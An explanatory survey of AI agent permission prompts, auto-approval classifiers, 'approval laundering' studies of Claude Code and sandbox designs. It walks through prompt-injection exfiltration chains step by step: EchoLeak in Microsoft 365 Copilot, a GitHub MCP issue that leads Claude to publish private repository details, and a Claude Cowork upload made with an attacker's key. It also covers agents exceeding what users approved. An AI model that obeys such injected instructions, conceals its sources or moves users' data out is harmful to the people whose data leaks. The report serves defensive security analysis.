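These are best-case results, because the researchers derived the scope statements from the answer key. Real users would have to write their own, and they may not want to decide in advance what to allow. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private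 data. Given the options "allow", "ask" and "never", they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back as prompts. Users had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group.

### An imperfect classifier or an inattentive human

The best evidence for automatic approval is the experiment with 1,053 testers. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, who blocked 13.6% themselves. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped 6 that it allowed. Its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. If the 100 risky actions in the earlier example were like these commands, reviewers like the testers would let 86 through and auto mode would let 11 through.

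That result applies to obvious danger and to people with little at stake. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command couldn't hurt them. A developer on a real system has more reason to check commands and has information the classifier lacks, such as which jobs belong to a colleague. Neither AmPermBench study tested human reviewers, so it is unknown whether people would do better than the classifiers on vague requests.

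Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the work they were doing, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

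Yan's independent study is less favourable to automation. Its figures imply that people who approved each action individually blocked about 60% of the excessive ones, compared with about 54% for an automated reviewer. These participants had only 18 prompts and no other work to do, and more than a third of the actions deserved refusal. A developer who sees hundreds of prompts, nearly all harmless, finds it much harder to stay alert. The two experiments are compatible if people can review a few meaningful questions reasonably well but do poorly with a long stream of prompts. Claude Code's data fit this explanation, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests.

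How much a classifier helps against prompt injection depends on the model it protects. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average with permission checks switched off, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. The attacks had been prepared against an older Claude model and didn't adapt to either product's defences. Willison would love to believe Anthropic's result but wants more independent confirmation.

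A classifier is clearly better than switching approval prompts off, and probably better than a tired user clicking through them. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security, because testers found ways to mislead it.

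Both companies also reduce how many actions anyone has to judge. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions that OpenAI published, 9,280 stayed inside Codex's sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7, and Codex stopped to ask the user in only 3 cases. A person can give three questions proper attention, but the sandbox has to be safe for the 9,280 actions that nobody reviewed. Approval by a person or a classifier helps only if the approved action is the one that runs, and *Approval Laundering* (2026) found that even a perfect classifier can't ensure this.

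## When the approved action is not the action that runs

Suppose the employee approves a reply that the mail assistant drafted, and the address on it turns out to be a mailing list. The harness sends exactly the message the employee saw, but it goes to 400 people. The employee may have read every word, and a classifier given the same draft would probably have approved it too, because the draft didn't show how many people would receive it.

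A September 2026 study coined the term "approval laundering" for cases in which a harness does something other than what the user approved. The study tested Claude Code on harmless tasks in specially prepared projects, with no attacker involved, and checked whether it went beyond an approval without asking again.

### Two conditions for a faithful approval

Call the user's approval a grant, *G*, and an action that the agent then proposes a call, *c*. The call has to be admissible under the grant, written *D*<sub>G</sub>(*c*), which means that the right agent is using the right tool in the right session, with arguments that the grant covers. Everything the call does also has to lie within what the grant permits:

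$$D_G(c)\quad\text{and}\quad E(c,\sigma)\subseteq \mathrm{Perm}_G(c).$$

Here *E*(*c*, σ) is the set of effects the call has when it runs in an environment in state σ, such as a project with particular files and settings. Perm<sub>G</sub>(*c*) is the set of effects the grant permits.

A harness can check admissibility by comparing values it has on record. Checking the effects is harder because they depend on σ, which is not part of the call. The same call can therefore stay within its approval in one project and exceed it in another.

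### A commit with one file too many

The version control system Git saves changes to a project's history in batches called commits. An ordinary commit includes only the changes that somebody has selected for it. In one of the study's scenarios, the user had approved a single, exactly worded commit command. The project also contained a file of scratch notes with an unselected edit, and a hook, which is a script that Git runs automatically before each commit. This hook selected every changed file.

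When the agent ran the approved command, the notes went into the commit. The call was admissible because the user had approved the command, but the grant did not permit one of its effects, saving the notes. Nobody had tampered with anything after the approval, since the hook was there from the start.

This happened in 9 of 20 runs, but the 45% rate is misleading because the notes ended up in every commit that went through. In ten of the other runs, the agent tried to commit only the source file, and Claude Code refused this more careful commit because its wording didn't match the approved command. In the last run, the agent never tried to commit.

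### Six kinds of mismatch

The study sorts mismatches into six kinds and tests two versions of one of them.

| Kind | What happened in the test | Runs with a mismatch | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | An approved test command started a process that read a file the approval didn't mention | 20 of 20 (100%) | 84–100% |
| Arguments | The approved commit included the notes | 9 of 20 (45%) | 26–66% |
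| Session | A saved approval was used in a later session | 20 of 20 (100%) | 84–100% |
| Tool, different name | The agent tried to reach the network through a tool the user hadn't approved for it | 0 of 19 (0%) | 0–17% |
| Tool, same name | The approved command name led to a different program | 20 of 20 (100%) | 84–100% |
| Delegation | A second agent used an approval given to the main one | 18 of 19 (95%) | 75–99% |
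| Description | The description meant for the user left out the name of the file the command touched | 2 of 20 (10%) | 3–30% |

Some of these results are intended behavior in Claude Code. When it asks permission to run a command, the user can often choose "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, this saves a rule for future sessions anywhere in the same repository. The study counts later use of such a rule as a mismatch, even though the user chose to allow it. The user could still forget that choice, which is a reason to let saved approvals expire. Approvals to modify files already end with the session.

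Delegation is similar. Claude Code can start subagents, which each take on part of a task. According to Anthropic, the built-in subagents inherit the permission rules of the conversation that started them, and rules in the settings file that allow an action apply to the whole session. In the test, the subagent ran the one harmless script the user had approved. The script did what the user had approved, and only the agent running it was different. That would matter if the subagent were less trustworthy than the main agent, for instance because it had been reading strangers' web pages.

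The two tool results show that the harness compares the tool and the command's text with what the user approved. Claude Code stopped the agent every time it switched to a tool that the user hadn't approved for the purpose. But when both matched, the harness had no information about which program the command name would start.

The scope and arguments results have much the same cause. In both, an approved command started a second program that did more than the command's text showed. The study acknowledges this overlap and separates the two only by which part of the approval a user would have had to examine.

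The 10% figure for descriptions is the least informative, because a program checked only whether the description contained any part of the file's name. A description can name the file and still mislead people about what will happen to it, and the study didn't test the descriptions on people.

### What the percentages measure

The confidence intervals are Wilson intervals, which behave sensibly when a result is close to 0% or 100%. If all *n* runs show a mismatch, the lower end of the 95% interval is

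$$\frac{n}{n+1.96^2},$$

which is 20/23.84, or 84%, for 20 runs. A true rate of 84% could therefore still plausibly have produced 20 mismatches in a row.

This calculation assumes that the runs were independent, but they weren't entirely, because all 138 began with extra instructions from plug-ins on the author's computer and a summary of the previous session. Independence matters less for the results at 100%, because the software determines the outcome once the agent issues the command. For those results, twenty runs demonstrate the mechanism about as well as two hundred would.

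The author built each project to contain one of these mismatches, so no interval could show how often they happen in ordinary work. The commit result shows that Claude Code won't notice if a project's hook selects every changed file, but not how many real projects have such a hook.

The rates also depend on how the author defined what an approval covers. For the test command, the author counted an effect as permitted if someone reading the approval text would expect it. The project's configuration named the extra file, but the author didn't assume that the user had read it. This definition is reasonable, but it is also reasonable to hold that anyone who lets an agent run a project's tests accepts whatever those tests normally read. Under this broader definition, the scope rate would fall from 100% to zero without any change in the agent's behaviour. The author didn't ask users what they thought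 they had approved.

One person designed the scenarios, wrote the scoring program and checked its verdicts. The checks exposed an error that had put the scope rate at 80% instead of 100%. The program had counted a run as safe if Claude Code refused any action in it, even one that came after the mismatch. But the same person could see the program's verdict while judging each run, so the agreement between their verdicts and the program's is weak evidence that the scoring is right.

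All the results come from one version of Claude Code running one model. An attempt to repeat the work on Codex failed because no approval step was found in the mode that scripts can run. It was unclear whether Codex was designed this way or had been misconfigured.

### Binding an approval to an action

One fix is to tie an approval to the details of the action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compares this to payment codes that European rules tie to one amount and one payee. It also cautions that approval can't stop effects that policy already allows.

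The author of the September study built a prototype called Approval Token, which binds an approval to seven details:

$$\text{token}=H_k(\text{person},\ \text{agent},\ \text{session},\ \text{tool},\ \text{arguments},\ \text{scope},\ \text{expiry}).$$

*H*<sub>k</sub> is a keyed hash, a function that turns these details and a secret key *k* into a short code. Changing any detail changes the code, and nobody without the key can compute a valid one. When the user gives approval, software outside the model creates and stores the token. Before each later call, the software recalculates the code from that call's details and blocks the call unless it finds a matching, unexpired token.

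Replaying the recorded actions from 118 runs through this check reduced delegation mismatches from 18 to 0 and session mismatches from 20 to 0, because the agent or session in the call no longer matched the one in the token. The token also blocked both kinds of mismatch in six new live runs, three for each kind.

The session result is weaker than it looks because Claude Code's saved rules don't record the session in which the user created them, so the token in the test named an invented earlier session. The test shows that the check rejects a different session, as designed. None of the six live runs finished its task, and the study didn't test whether the token could allow a legitimate delegation while blocking an improper one. If every subagent needed fresh approval, users would face many more prompts and more approval fatigue.

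The token made no difference to the scope mismatches, which stayed at 20 of 20. Commits that included the notes fell only from 9 to 8. The token had no information about the notes and blocked that one commit only because the agent had added a harmless status check to the approved command, while the token required an exact match. Claude Code had let the combined command through because, as Anthropic explains, it checks each part of a combined command separately and doesn't ask for approval of parts that only read.

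The formal condition explains this pattern. Comparing a call with a token tests whether the call is admissible. In the scope and commit cases it already was, since the person, agent, session, tool and text were all correct. Comparing those details more exactly can't help when none of them has changed. The study didn't try the token on commands whose names led to a different program, but the token should fail there for the same reason.

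If a user allows any command that begins a certain way, the token can bind only that pattern, because the full commands aren't known yet, and it then accepts every command that matches.

A token also works only if its key stays secret. The prototype never passed the key to the model, but it stored the key in a file that the agent's user account could read. A real deployment would have to keep the key somewhere the agent can't reach, such as under a separate account or in dedicated hardware.

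### Predicting effects before the user decides

To catch the notes, a harness would have to work out what the commit would do in that particular project. Checking whether the project had changed since the approval wouldn't be enough, because the hook was already there. The study proposes inspecting hooks and build scripts at the time of approval but doesn't test the idea.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Agent Approval Laundering*, a separate study by different researchers despite the similar title. They examined the records that approvals leave behind, which can name the approved command correctly and still omit something the command sets off. They sorted effects into six broad classes, including starting a process, changing a file and using the network, and then compared 111 approval records with what actually ran.

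| Source of the records | Records | Omitted an effect | Still omitted after adding general knowledge of the command | Still omitted after also reading the project's files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built tests | 60 | 30 | 15 | 13 |
| Shared tests run on five products | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public software projects | 11 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The last row covers eleven runs of eight projects. Ten of the eleven records omitted something, but most of the omissions were effects any developer would expect. In a typical case, the record listed an installation command only as starting a process, although the installation also wrote files. Two omissions remained even with general knowledge added. Both were calls to a documentation tool that contacted a remote server, a fact evident only from the project's configuration. They occurred in GitHub Copilot CLI and Qwen Code, so the problem isn't limited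 to Claude Code.

Zhang and colleagues treat a gap as a failure of authorisation only if the missing effect would have changed the decision. None of the 40 gaps came with enough evidence to tie a completed approval to the exact conditions in which the command ran.

They also prove that if two runs produce identical records and only one should go ahead, no checker that relies only on the record can be certain to decide both correctly. The logic is the same as in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof about real and invented approvals, except that here the difference is hidden in the project instead of in an email.

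The researchers propose predicting a command's effects from the project's files and adding them to the record before anyone decides whether to approve the command. They finalized their prediction program before testing it on 18 projects they hadn't used to develop it, 17 of which ran far enough to score. The number of effects missing from the records fell from 10 to 3, and the program predicted the exact set of effects in 13 projects, compared with 9 when it used the command alone. In Claude Code, the check added less than a tenth of a second per command.

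The accompanying policy asked for another approval in 17 of the 18 projects, although in nine of these the command alone had already disclosed every kind of effect the run had. A more selective rule, tested afterwards on the same data, asked in only 7 of the 18, but it failed to ask in two of the seven projects where the command alone had left something out. Given approval fatigue, the more selective rule may protect people better even though it misses more.

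### Checking a description instead of an effect

Zhang and colleagues also ran the same build command in two projects. One project's build script only wrote a file, while the other's also made a network request. A check that read the scripts allowed the first build and stopped the second, as it should have. The researchers then rewrote the second script in five ways, and the check stopped three versions but allowed two. Reading a project's scripts reveals more than reading the command, but the checker is still reading text and can misjudge what the script will do.

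Command filters, which look for dangerous commands before they run, have a similar weakness. *GuardFall* (Ben Simon, June 2026) surveyed 11 open-source agents and found that 10 had filters that judged text the shell later interpreted differently.

All these checks examine a description of an action and assume that its effects will match. This assumption is usually good enough to make the checks useful, but they can't guarantee a limit on the effects. Anthropic acknowledges this about its own permission rules. A rule against a command covers the form that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". A rule against reading a file doesn't cover a script that opens the file. Anthropic recommends a sandbox for limits that hold regardless of how an action is described.

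A sandbox wouldn't have kept the notes out of the commit, though, because they were in the project folder where the agent was supposed to work. A harness could catch that mistake afterward, because a commit stays on the user's computer until somebody sends it elsewhere. It could compare the files in the commit with the ones the user selected, and undo the commit if they differ. The message to the mailing list can't be undone, so the harness has to check its effect before sending it. For example, it could look up the address and show the employee that the reply will go to 400 people. In both cases the harness gets the facts from the affected system and doesn't rely on the agent's wording.

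Even a correct account of each action can leave out what the actions do together. The employee might let the assistant copy figures from a confidential file into a draft, and later let it send that draft to a customer, without remembering where the figures came from. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a ledger that tracks where data came from and uses that history to show the consequence of the pending action. The employee would then see that sending the draft will disclose figures from the confidential file. When the ledger's monitor could also block actions, it sharply reduced the number of unsafe effects that went through.

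## EchoLeak and the crossing of several safeguards in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Data can also leak when an AI assistant only answers a question and there is no action for anyone to approve. In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found such a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams, Word and Microsoft's other office programs. An email from outside a company could cause Copilot's answer to leak internal data to the sender. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) calls it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that the victim didn't have to click anything or interact with the email.

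The victim did have to use Copilot. Before the model answers a question, Copilot searches the user's mail and files for relevant text and adds it to the input. The attacker's email could stay in the mailbox until a question led Copilot to retrieve it. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the attack required an outsider who could email an employee, and an employee who sometimes asked Copilot to summarise recent messages or find information about a project. Almost any company that uses Copilot meets these conditions.

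Reddy and Gujral worked from public accounts and ran no experiments. Microsoft's filters are proprietary, so part of their explanation is inference.

### What each safeguard left to the others

Microsoft's injection classifier screened text for instructions aimed at Copilot. Aim's researchers wrote their email as a business request to its human recipient, and the classifier missed it. The classifier could catch only attacks that looked different from office mail, the same weakness OpenAI found in input filters. The miss would have been tolerable if later safeguards had kept the data from leaving.

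Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so the attacker needed another way to get data out. Web addresses can carry data, as in the ShadowLeak case, so Microsoft removed outside links from Copilot's answers. But its filter recognised only one way of writing a link, while the software that displayed the answer also accepted another. The safeguard depended on both programs identifying links in the same way. GuardFall found the same kind of mismatch between command filters and the shell.

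A link that got past the filter would still have needed the user to click it. Images removed that safeguard because browsers load them automatically. To limit this, Microsoft had a content security policy, which is a list of the sites from which a page may load content. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, so the browser blocked requests to it.

However, the list included some of Microsoft's own services, and one of them fetched content from other sites on request. The browser contacted this approved service, which then contacted the attacker's server. The policy could stop a leak only if approved services did not pass requests on to other sites. Anthropic's Claude Cowork later had a leak through an approved destination too.

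The user might still have noticed an unfamiliar email among the sources for the answer, so the email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it. At most, the user would have noticed a broken image.

### Why the layers didn't multiply

If three safeguards each let through one attack in ten and fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets past all three, so an attacker who guesses blindly needs about 1,000 attempts on average. But an attacker who can tell which safeguard stopped an attempt can work on them one at a time, keeping whatever already works. That takes about ten attempts per safeguard, or 30 in total.

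In Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Aim's researchers got past the classifier and the link filter before they turned to images and the list of approved sites. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that studying Copilot's inner workings took about three months. That much work would deter a casual attacker, but probably not one who could reuse the result against many companies.

Each step in the chain was something that Microsoft had reason to allow:

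- Copilot reads mail that its user has received.
- It searches files that its user may open.
- It puts what it finds into an answer for that user.
- The browser loads an image from a Microsoft service.
- That service fetches content from another site.

Banning any of these steps would have taken a feature away from users. The harm came from combining them, which let a stranger's text determine which private data Copilot looked up and where the data went. None of the safeguards checked for this combination. Gruss expects a lasting fix to require either a clearer separation of trusted and untrusted data or mandatory controls in the surrounding application.

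### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, defines the trifecta as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Willison had already applied the term to EchoLeak on the day the vulnerability became public. Untrusted content is the source and external communication is the sink. The rule is never to give one agent all three, since removing any one prevents the theft.

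Willison addresses the rule mainly to people who connect their own tools. A vendor can close a leak in its own product, but it can't protect every combination of tools users assemble. He also distrusts filters that vendors advertise as catching 95% of attacks, because missing 5% is unacceptable in web security.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. It says that until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working on its own should have at most two of three abilities in a session: processing untrustworthy input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three must have human approval or another reliable check. The rule covers harmful changes, such as deleting files, as well as data theft.

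Each way of complying gives up some useful work.

| What the agent goes without | Meta's example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | An internal coding agent that reads only material from trusted authors | Handling mail or bug reports from strangers |
| Private data and sensitive systems | A research agent whose browser has none of the user's logins | Answering from the user's own mail and files |
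| Free action and communication | A travel agent that asks before every booking and opens only addresses from trusted sources | Finishing a task while the user is away |

The mail assistant needs all three to tell a new customer when an order will ship. If it reads only mail from known senders, it never receives the question, and without the orders file it can't answer. The remaining option is to have the employee approve every reply. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning, as most of the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment did. An agent can sometimes avoid the choice by changing configuration partway through. For example, it might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

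Both rules also require the developer to know every way data can leave the system. Displaying an answer in Copilot turned out to be a form of external communication. A careful designer might have missed this because Copilot couldn't send email by itself, counted only two of the three properties, and judged it safe. Willison warns that the ways out are "almost limitless" and lists images and clickable links among them.

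### The GitHub connector

A leak through GitHub, the code-hosting service, didn't require the attacker to defeat any filter on links or images. GitHub's connector gives an AI assistant access to both public and private code repositories through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking assistants to other software. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository.

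Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asked Claude 4 Opus to look through the open issues in a public repository. One issue contained a prompt injection. Claude then read the user's private repositories and published details from them in a proposed change to the public one, including the names of private projects, a plan to move to South America and a salary. By default, the assistant asked for approval before each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to allow calls permanently.

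Every tool worked as intended, and Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching the connector alone. It proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session. This rule would have stopped the leak even if nobody recognised the malicious issue, but it would also prevent some ordinary work, such as updating a program together with a library kept in another repository. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, but a harness can apply this one by comparing two repository names.

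GitHub (2025) responded in August by scanning the connector's calls to public repositories for secrets such as access keys and blocking any call that contained one unless the user chose to proceed. It warned that the scan wouldn't stop leaks of other data. The scan would probably have missed the salary and the plan to move abroad in the demonstration, because neither is a secret of this kind.

In December 2025, GitHub added an optional lockdown mode that filters content by author. According to GitHub's documentation, in public repositories the agent then receives only content from people with permission to change the code. This blocks injections from strangers but also their bug reports, which are a large part of why public projects accept issues.

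Lockdown mode had its own flaw, which GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) describes. When several people used one server, the server ran its trust checks for all of them with the credentials of whoever had signed in first. This made it a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

### What Microsoft changed after EchoLeak

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 but found related problems in May. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft completed the fix in May, before the public disclosure on June 11, and that Copilot now strips some links and embedded images from outside content.

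Companies can also use optional controls, described in SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability*, that keep Copilot from processing outside email or from reading email with a sensitivity label. Excluding outside email removes one part of the trifecta, but Copilot then can't help with customers' messages. Reddy and Gujral prefer that Copilot answer from internal sources by default and include outside ones only when the user asks. That would protect someone who asks about an internal project, but not someone who asks Copilot to compare a supplier's email with the company's own files.

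Microsoft's advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Outsiders would have trouble checking that nobody exploited EchoLeak. The victim's browser contacted only a Microsoft service, so a company's network records would have shown nothing obviously wrong. According to the same paper, ShadowLeak could have been even harder to trace, because the request came from OpenAI's servers and might not have appeared in the victim's records.

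### Later leaks in Copilot

In July 2025, Microsoft wrote that when someone reports a flaw, it looks for variants and protects against the general class of flaw. It had already blocked leaks through images after an earlier report, and had taken similar steps against certain untrusted links. Several chains of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot show roughly how well this approach has worked.

| Case | What the user had to do | How the data got out | Fixed |
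|---|---|---|---|
| Leak reported in February 2024 | Click a link in Copilot's answer | The link | July 2024 |
| EchoLeak | Use Copilot | An image request through an approved Microsoft service | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Click a link to a Microsoft site | An image request through another approved Microsoft service | By June 2026 |
| ReLeak (three chains) | Use Copilot | An image, a link to a saved file, or code | September to November 2026 |

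*Trust No AI* (2024) describes the 2024 leak, which also began with an email. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reported a chain of three weaknesses that might each have seemed manageable alone. The last step was the same as EchoLeak's, except that a different Microsoft service passed the request on. Microsoft had a safeguard that made Copilot's answers harmless, but it took effect only once an answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer and loaded its images while Copilot was still writing. Varonis recommends cleaning the output before any of it appears, and checking the list of approved sites for services that fetch addresses on request. The second measure would also have applied to EchoLeak.

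UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* notes that the SearchLeak patch closed one attack path but left the underlying architecture unchanged. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported CoSnitch, another chain of flaws in Microsoft's Copilot that could leak sensitive data.

ReLeak became public on December 3, 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that each of the three attack chains began with an email that the victim never had to open, and that the sandbox's documented block on outgoing traffic failed. Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026) reports that the researchers came from the team that had found EchoLeak. They concluded that "too little progress has been made" and knew of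 no real attacks, although the headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) refers to hackers and a campaign.

Anthropic has had the same problem. In 2026, Ayush Paul found a hole in Claude's web-fetching tool, which Willison had admired for the way it was designed to prevent data leaks.

These disclosures show that this class of attack still works, but not how hard it has become to carry out. Researchers publish the chains that work, and nobody outside Microsoft knows how many attempts its safeguards stop. SearchLeak needed a click that EchoLeak didn't, which might have been a sign of progress, but ReLeak again needed no click. The recurrence of the approved-service problem is more informative, because Microsoft could have looked for it without predicting any new injection, just by reviewing which approved services would forward a request elsewhere.

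## What Anthropic's sandboxes stopped and what they let through

Copilot enforced its list of approved sites exactly as Microsoft had written it, and data still got out. Anthropic found a similar gap in a much stricter limit, a sandbox around the agent's code. It described that failure and several others in a May 2026 engineering account of how it contains its agents. Willison (2026) welcomed the account because sandbox makers rarely document their sandboxes well enough for outsiders to know how far to trust them.

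Anthropic divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage a failure could do, which it calls the blast radius. Better training makes failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access. By May 2026, Claude routinely had enough access to take down an internal service, which Anthropic would have refused to grant a year earlier. Containment caps the damage by limiting what the agent can do.

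### Three ways to contain an agent

Anthropic built a different kind of containment for each of three products.

| | Temporary container (claude.ai) | Operating-system sandbox (Claude Code) | Virtual machine (Claude Cowork's first design) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent's code can reach | Files from the current session, on Anthropic's servers | Most of the computer for reading, the project folder for writing, and no network until the user allows a destination | The folder the user connects, Claude's settings folder and approved network destinations |
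| What the user must judge | No individual commands | Whether to trust a project, and whether a command may go beyond the sandbox | Which folders and connectors to add |
| Main cost | No lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files | Some tools don't work inside it, and the user has to understand shell commands | Slower start-up, and less visibility for security software |

The chat product claude.ai runs Claude's code in a container, an isolated environment that disappears when the session ends. The code has no access to the user's computer, so Anthropic mainly had to protect its own servers and keep customers' sessions apart. The drawback is that Claude can't work directly on a project stored on the user's machine.

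Claude Code's sandbox uses restrictions built into the operating system, which also apply to any program that a command starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why the sandbox needs limits on both files and network traffic. Without a network limit, a deceived agent could send out any secret it could read. Without a file limit, it could change system files to gain network access.

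The sandbox's defaults were fairly loose. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, commands could read the entire computer except for certain blocked folders. Unless a developer blocked more folders, the network limit was often the only barrier to stored credentials being sent out. The sandbox also covered only shell commands. If a command failed inside it, Claude could run the command outside with the user's approval. If the sandbox couldn't start, Claude Code showed a warning and ran commands without it. Organisations can switch off both exceptions. For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends putting all of Claude Code inside a sandbox.

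Claude Cowork is an agent for general office work, and Anthropic didn't expect its users to judge shell commands. So it ran Cowork in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system inside the real one, and kept credentials outside the VM. Users could connect a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete.

At first the agent loop also ran inside the VM, so no outside component could grant Claude an exception. But Cowork stopped working whenever the VM failed to start, so Anthropic moved the loop onto the user's computer and left code execution in the VM. It says this had minimal effect on security because the VM still restricts the code. But Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* explains that Claude's own file edits and web requests then also ran on the user's computer. A permission system in the application had replaced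 the VM's isolation for those actions.

### Fewer permission prompts

In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The remaining prompts also deserve more attention, because they mostly concern actions that the sandbox would block.

Fewer approval prompts should help people pay attention. But most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command even early in a session, so most of the benefit of sandboxing has to come from the sandbox itself.

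The 84% figure measures interruptions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful actions occurred before and after sandboxing. Anthropic's staff may also use Claude Code differently from other developers.

### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

When a developer opens an unfamiliar folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust it. Project settings in the folder can define hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as start-up. Claude Code used to read these settings as it started, before asking about trust. A developer who downloaded a stranger's project to review a proposed change could therefore run the stranger's command just by opening Claude Code there.

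This attack worked because the harness ran a sensible guardrail too late, so it didn't have to deceive the model. Anthropic received three reports of flaws of this kind between mid-2025 and January 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) describes one that Anthropic had fixed by October 2025. Check Point, a security company, found that project settings could also expose the developer's API key before the developer gave consent. In a shared workspace, a thief with that key could read, change or delete colleagues' files.

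Anthropic fixed each flaw by making Claude Code wait until the user has accepted the folder before it interprets the project's settings or runs anything they define. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings like a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the user's computer.

The fix lets users decide again whether to accept a folder, but it doesn't make that decision easier. According to Anthropic's documentation, hooks run outside the shell sandbox, so a developer who accepts a folder may be allowing commands they have never read. Running all of Claude Code, including its hooks, inside a sandbox would limit the damage if a developer accepts a folder carelessly.

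### The leak from Claude Cowork

Cowork's VM could send traffic only to approved destinations. These included Anthropic's API, the interface through which software uses Claude, because Cowork couldn't work without it. In January 2026, days after Cowork's launch, the security firm PromptArmor showed that a user's files could leak through the API. The Decoder reports that the attack began with a document containing hidden instructions, which could pass for the kind of harmless file users were already sharing online.

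The document also contained a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used that key to upload files from the user's folder to the attacker's account. A proxy, software that relays and checks network traffic, let the upload through because Anthropic's address was on the allowlist.

For a request *r* and a list *A* of allowed hosts, the proxy had applied this rule:

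$$\text{allow } r \iff \mathrm{host}(r)\in A.$$

For traffic to its API, Anthropic added a condition:

$$\text{allow } r \iff \mathrm{host}(r)\in A \ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{token}(r)=t_{\text{session}}.$$

Here *t*<sub>session</sub> is the temporary credential that Cowork issued to that VM. A request with anyone else's key now fails, even though its destination is still on the list. The new proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch content from another address. EchoLeak relied on an approved service that forwarded requests in a similar way.

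Anthropic put the new check inside the VM because only the VM had a record of which credential belonged to the user's session. Anthropic's servers couldn't have distinguished the upload from an ordinary customer upload made with a valid key.

The leak resembles Hardy's confused deputy, a compiler that used its own permission to carry out a user's request, except that Claude used the attacker's permission to move the user's data. In both cases the check did not cover whose authority came with the request.

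Anthropic could have closed this gap before Cowork existed. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that the same weakness became known in Claude Code in October 2025 and that, according to PromptArmor, Anthropic acknowledged it but did not fix it. Anthropic had advised users not to give the agent access to sensitive local files, which left office workers to make judgements that the VM was supposed to spare them.

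### What an allowlist grants

Anthropic had thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations. After the leak, it concluded that an allowlist is better understood as a grant of capability. If *F*(*h*) is the set of functions that a host *h* offers, allowing every host in *A* grants

$$\bigcup_{h\in A}F(h),$$

which means every function at every allowed host, including functions that the developer didn't have in mind.

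Suppose the company lets its mail assistant contact a file-sharing service to download suppliers' price lists. The service also accepts uploads to any customer's account, so the assistant can now send files to strangers. A narrower rule would allow only downloads from the suppliers' folders.

Claude Code on the web applies this kind of rule to Git. A proxy outside the sandbox checks which repository and branch the agent is trying to change. If they match the task, the proxy adds the real credential, which never enters the sandbox, and forwards the request to GitHub. The agent can therefore save its work without general access to the user's GitHub account.

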